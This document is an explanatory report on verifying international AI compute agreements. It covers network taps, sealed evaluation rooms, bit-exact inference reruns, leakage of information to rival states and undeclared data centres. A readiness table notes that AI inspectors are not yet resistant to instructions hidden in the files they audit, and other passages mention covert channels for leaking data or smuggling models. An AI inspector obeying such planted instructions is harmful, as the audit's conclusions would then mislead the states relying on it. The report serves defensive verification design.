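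Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes such a system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from June 2026. Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are rival states with excellent hackers, and that each government may be colluding with all its domestic companies. The parties should be able to add the equipment to existing AI chips within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

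The design does not have to make cheating impossible, because a state that signs an agreement and breaks it will want to avoid getting caught. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the gain is 5 and the cost of getting caught is 20, a 30 percent chance of detection is enough.

### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on a pod, a group of a few hundred connected chips. The question arrives over an optical fibre, where a network tap copies all the traffic, divides it into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. The tap has no information about where the question begins or ends. Nobody can reprogram its logic, so hackers have little to attack.

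The hashes go to both governments. The chip owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. The owner keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what the traffic behind each range of hashes contains. The verifier has only the hashes, and no confidential data has left the building, even in encrypted form.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into an evaluation environment, an isolated computer room inside the owner's data centre. The owner must then load the traffic those hashes were made from, the matching entries in the manifest and the details needed to repeat the calculation.

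The room contains at least three sets of computers, supplied by the owner, the verifier and a third party. They use separate sets because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden weaknesses. Each set reassembles the question and answer from the traffic, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and runs the model on the question again. Fast commercial chips can do this last, computationally heavy step even if nobody trusts them. They receive the question but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip has no answer to copy. A small, simple device then compares the new answer with the recorded one.

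Software then checks whether the job followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list. If all three sets of computers produce the same result, it is released from the room. The output might be only the hashes the verifier had picked if the check finds no violation, or the hashes of the suspicious data if it does. The owner's equipment resends the output as a fresh signal, which removes any message the verifier's computer might have hidden in the timing or light of the original. The verifier gets a copy back and can confirm that the owner didn't change the output.

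An owner fails a challenge outright if it cannot produce data matching a hash. If the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have misdescribed the job, or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate. A dishonest verifier could exploit this by making its computer cause a mismatch whenever it found something interesting. Each such mismatch would reveal one bit of information, so the parties have to agree in advance on how many mismatches they will tolerate.

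### What works so far

The rerun must reproduce the recorded answer exactly, or many checks would end in arguments about rounding. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that inference, the use of a finished model, repeated exactly on ordinary Nvidia chips with unmodified software if the type of chip, the weights, the way the chips shared the work, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

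Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. For one part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models are mixture-of-experts models, but Cankaya found no new type of arithmetic in the one he inspected.

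Rounding can expose hidden work. If the owner slips an unreported request into a batch, the batch size changes and the reported answers may round differently, in which case the rerun will not match. But batch size does not always affect rounding. In Cankaya's tests, it stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek built V4's software to give the same results at any batch size. An agreement could require software whose rounding depends on batch size, so that verifiers could detect extra requests.

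The checks need little computing. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 randomly chosen requests would give about a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1 percent of all requests. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, doing this every day would occupy about three server processors, or at least 30 counting the extra work of imitating a chip's rounding.

Other parts of the system are at different stages, according to Cankaya's proposal.

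| Part | What exists | What nobody has shown yet |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use | Whether simple fibre splitters work on the fastest links inside AI clusters |
| Filters for messages hidden in network traffic | A Rice University prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that rival states could accept |
| Isolated evaluation room | Nuclear arms-control systems that give inspectors only a yes or no | A room that keeps working when rival states attack it, and a secure way to power it |
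| Memory tests, which fill a machine's memory to leave no room for hidden data | Early experiments | A timing test that can tell one server's memory from another's |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration that told training from inference using power and temperature data | Resistance to instructions hidden in the files they read |

The system is less ready for training runs than for inference. During training, chips exchange data over internal links that carry far more traffic than the cluster's link to the outside world. The parties could treat the whole cluster as one pod and tap only its outside links, or they could record random samples of the internal traffic. Training software also more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can avoid this. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

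A company could still use inference records to support a claim that it has paused training, if reruns confirm that answering customers took up nearly all of a cluster's chip time.

An owner might try to train a model secretly and smuggle it past the tap, perhaps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that blocking such leaks completely is unrealistic, but that defences could hold them below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at eight bits per parameter, would take about 170 years to send out. A 500-word answer from a hidden model would take less than half a minute, so the defences would be much better at keeping a secret model in the building than at preventing its owner from using it there.

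False alarms are a harder problem. Some rules, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, require more judgement than a limit on compute does, and Cankaya would have AI inspectors apply them. Commenters on the draft objected that these inspectors would often be wrong. An inspector that made 3,000 checks a day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them would raise about 1,100 false alarms a year. A cheater could hide among them as the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya acknowledges that it is difficult to tell a fault from a violation but leaves the investigation procedure to later work.

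### Two earlier designs

Harack, Trager and colleagues had already proposed a similar system in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Rival states would build and guard a neutral data centre together. The owner's chips or network equipment would produce hash commitments. The owner would then send the underlying data to the neutral site, where software would test it without letting either state read it. The verifier could also keep its tests secret, making it harder for the owner to prepare for them.

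The two commitment methods need different hardware. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on data none of them can see. The other adds new devices to the network, as Cankaya proposes. Harack and colleagues think states could use both, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Owners would declare their weights, data and code through technology that keeps this information confidential. The verifier, which could be a government or a third party, would receive little more than a judgement about compliance.

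| | Where inspectors' software reads the records | What the verifier learns | Hardware | Readiness, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's proposal | A sealed room in the owner's data centre | Hashes, then an answer in an agreed format | Taps, fibre splitters, three sets of computers | Mostly available parts, but with many open engineering questions |
| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data centre | Hashes and test results | Confidential computing on existing chips, or new network devices | Rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after a few years of serious work |
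| Baker and colleagues | Secure chips, or small clusters that both sides guard | A judgement about compliance, and who owns large clusters | Secure chips, taps or sensors; none for the three layers that rely on people | People-based layers could start soon; technical layers will probably be possible to evade until research advances |

With Cankaya's rooms, the data never leaves the owner's site, but guards must protect a room at every monitored data centre. Using a neutral data centre means fewer places to guard, but the owner has to send its secrets there. Cankaya also raises the possibility of shared rooms and leaves the choice open.

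Harack and colleagues estimate that states could design, build and install network devices in perhaps as little as several months. That looks optimistic, since in June 2026 Cankaya still listed basic questions about how to install and power the taps. Confidential computing is further along. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to test models confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial chip maker to keep their secrets.

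Power meters would need no access to the owner's data, but the owner could still hide some work. Suppose a declared job could plausibly use anything from 80 to 100 units of energy, and the meter reads 100. If the job used only 80, the owner could have used the other 20 for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a verifier can narrow this range by rerunning the declared work. A small range remains because the verifier's hardware is not identical to the owner's.

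The designs are also better suited to broad claims about training data than to narrow ones. Baker and colleagues limit their work to activities that take thousands of chips for several months. That scope includes a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, which a developer could break with very little computing. A sealed room could let software search the data without letting anyone copy it. The search might show that a run used mostly licensed text, but it would be much weaker evidence that the run had left out one author's book.

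### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that would reassure a state that its rival is complying can also reveal the rival's weaknesses. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which satellites can see, with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

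In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this argument to AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it starts. To check this, a monitor might ask for chip counts, utilisation and network traffic, but these would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do national-security work.

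Daley's main claim is that the fear of spying can reinforce itself. Better analysis lets a rival infer more from each piece of data, so the inspected state hands over less. The rival is then less sure that the inspected state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Narrow answers can reveal more when combined with each other and with outside information. Suppose the monitor reports each day only whether a declared run is under way at one site, and the reports show that a run lasted 60 days. If satellite pictures suggest that the site has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a rival could assume 40 percent utilisation and estimate that the run used about 10²⁶ FLOP. This is collateral inference, and software that combines many sources will get better at it. *When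 Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) mathematically analyses a related problem in debates between AI systems, where accurate transcripts can gradually reveal hidden information, and so can a decision to end the debate early.

An answer also reveals less when it is predictable. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". If the four replies were equally likely, each would carry two bits, and 1,000 questions could reveal 2,000 bits. When the owner complies, the replies will mostly be the expected ones and reveal far less. Daley's concern is therefore more serious for frequent, detailed reports than for occasional pass-or-fail checks.

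If each hash in Cankaya's system covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes would show how busy a cluster is, even before anyone opens a record. Sending the hashes in batches would hide the exact timing but not the daily total. The owner could hide the total by adding meaningless traffic, but this would use bandwidth and give the verifier more records to check.

There is some historical evidence that fear of spying leads states to restrict access. Concern for trade secrets is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection reveals little new if the other side's spies already know what it would show.

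Restricting access does not necessarily increase doubt. An owner can replace a full log with a reliable pass-or-fail result and still give the verifier everything it needs. Doubt grows when the owner withholds information that bears on the claim, such as the total number of chips.

Daley gives a good example of how politics can raise the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that seven visits were enough and three too few. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A country could cheat on a full ban by muffling an explosion in a large cavity, and Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, adds that opponents of the ban stressed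 the assumptions that made this look easy.

A verifier can sometimes get stronger proof without a new kind of access. Ten times as many random checks can rule out a share of false records about a tenth as large, while still testing only the same narrow question. But no number of checks at declared sites can settle a suspicion about a secret site.

Daley's loop is therefore a danger but not inevitable. His evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons, since no AI agreement of this kind exists to test his argument on. He also assumes that both countries want some warning of what the other is doing, and he accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

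### Filterability

Daley calls his remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that the inspected state does not have to trust inspectors to ignore the rest. The state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and released.

Daley would have a technical body specify what each device could reveal beyond the agreed claim, then test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He also wants a limit on how long anyone keeps the records. Cankaya's proposal meets part of this standard because the owner sees everything that leaves the taps and the sealed room, but it does not measure what a rival could learn by combining years of answers with satellite images and hiring records.

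The evidence that filterability can work is limited. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he accepts that this does not show the approach would hold across a whole inspection system under attack by a hostile state. *Agentic Witnessing* offers narrower evidence from formal checks of its protocol. The checks cover the case of an owner who shows the auditor two versions of the same file, and they show that a "false" verdict is as hard to deny later as a "true" one. They cannot show that the AI auditor will judge a file correctly.

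Filterability also doesn't control information from outside the system. An intelligence agency can combine an inspector's answer with intercepted messages, and no rule about the sealed room will prevent that. Daley expects his measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

Daley also recommends testing possible ways to cheat before negotiators take fixed positions. The parties would agree in advance on which threats to test against. The testers would disclose their funding and report how uncertain their results are, and independent teams would repeat the work. An international group of scientists spent two decades on joint tests of seismic monitoring, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests incorporated many of the group's ideas. AI changes too fast for a process that slow, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that states could begin separately or unofficially.

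### Records that a later analyst may read

Cankaya regards stored records as an advantage because the verifier can challenge old hashes again. A cheater who evades today's software must also evade whatever the verifier uses in five years.

The inspected state faces the same uncertainty, because an answer it releases today may contain facts that nobody yet knows how to extract. Daley warns that the state must consider what a rival may learn from the records with future tools. DePue, for example, identified the type of chip from DeepSeek-V3's weights almost two years after the company had published them.

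Until the owner deletes its stored traffic, a spy who breaks in could steal a detailed history of the cluster. The owner cannot delete the hashes and answers that the verifier already holds. If the taps add no secret random value before hashing, the verifier could hash a public file the same way years later and check for a match to learn whether the cluster had downloaded it.

Deleting the traffic after a year would limit the damage from a theft but would also prevent any later check. As a compromise, the verifier might use the hashes to choose a random sample to be kept longer, so that the owner could not discard the most incriminating records. The rest of the evidence would still be gone if someone reported a violation after the year was up.

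Slow inspections are also a problem, because if the verifier opens a record six months after a forbidden run began, the owner may already have finished the model and copied it. Daley points out that such a discovery provides information but comes too late to be a warning. He wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenges, but the owner's sensitive information would then have less time to go out of date before an inspector's software reads it.

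### Chips without a tap

An undeclared data centre would have no taps and produce no hashes. One commenter on Cankaya's proposal argued that it would need chip tracking that both sides trust, because otherwise a government and its companies could build a site the verifier did not know about. Cankaya appears to have replied, agreeing that the problem is very important but treating it as outside the design because its solutions are more political than technical.

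Baker and colleagues explain that the weakest part of a verification system largely determines how well it works, because a cheater will choose the easiest route. If sealed records would expose a forbidden run at a declared site 95 percent of the time, but intelligence agencies would find a secret site only 20 percent of the time, a careful cheater would use the secret site and face a 20 percent risk of being caught. Improving the taps would not change that risk. If monitoring makes declared chips slow or expensive to use, it may encourage owners to put more chips elsewhere.

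Small sites are especially hard to find. At the ratio of power to chips that Epoch AI estimated for the Horinger site, 10,000 H100s would need about 21 megawatts. Shavit calculated that 314 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a year, and at the same ratio they would need only about two-thirds of a megawatt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI research takes relatively few chips, although chips and data centres are its only inputs that leave a notable physical trace. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state could divide a large hidden run among buildings that each look unremarkable.

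A chip directory like Shavit's would narrow the gap, but it would miss smuggled chips and chips made in secret factories. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could reveal some of these. But a government that learns of a hidden site from an informant faces the disclosure dilemma that kept the United States silent about Pakistan in 1978.
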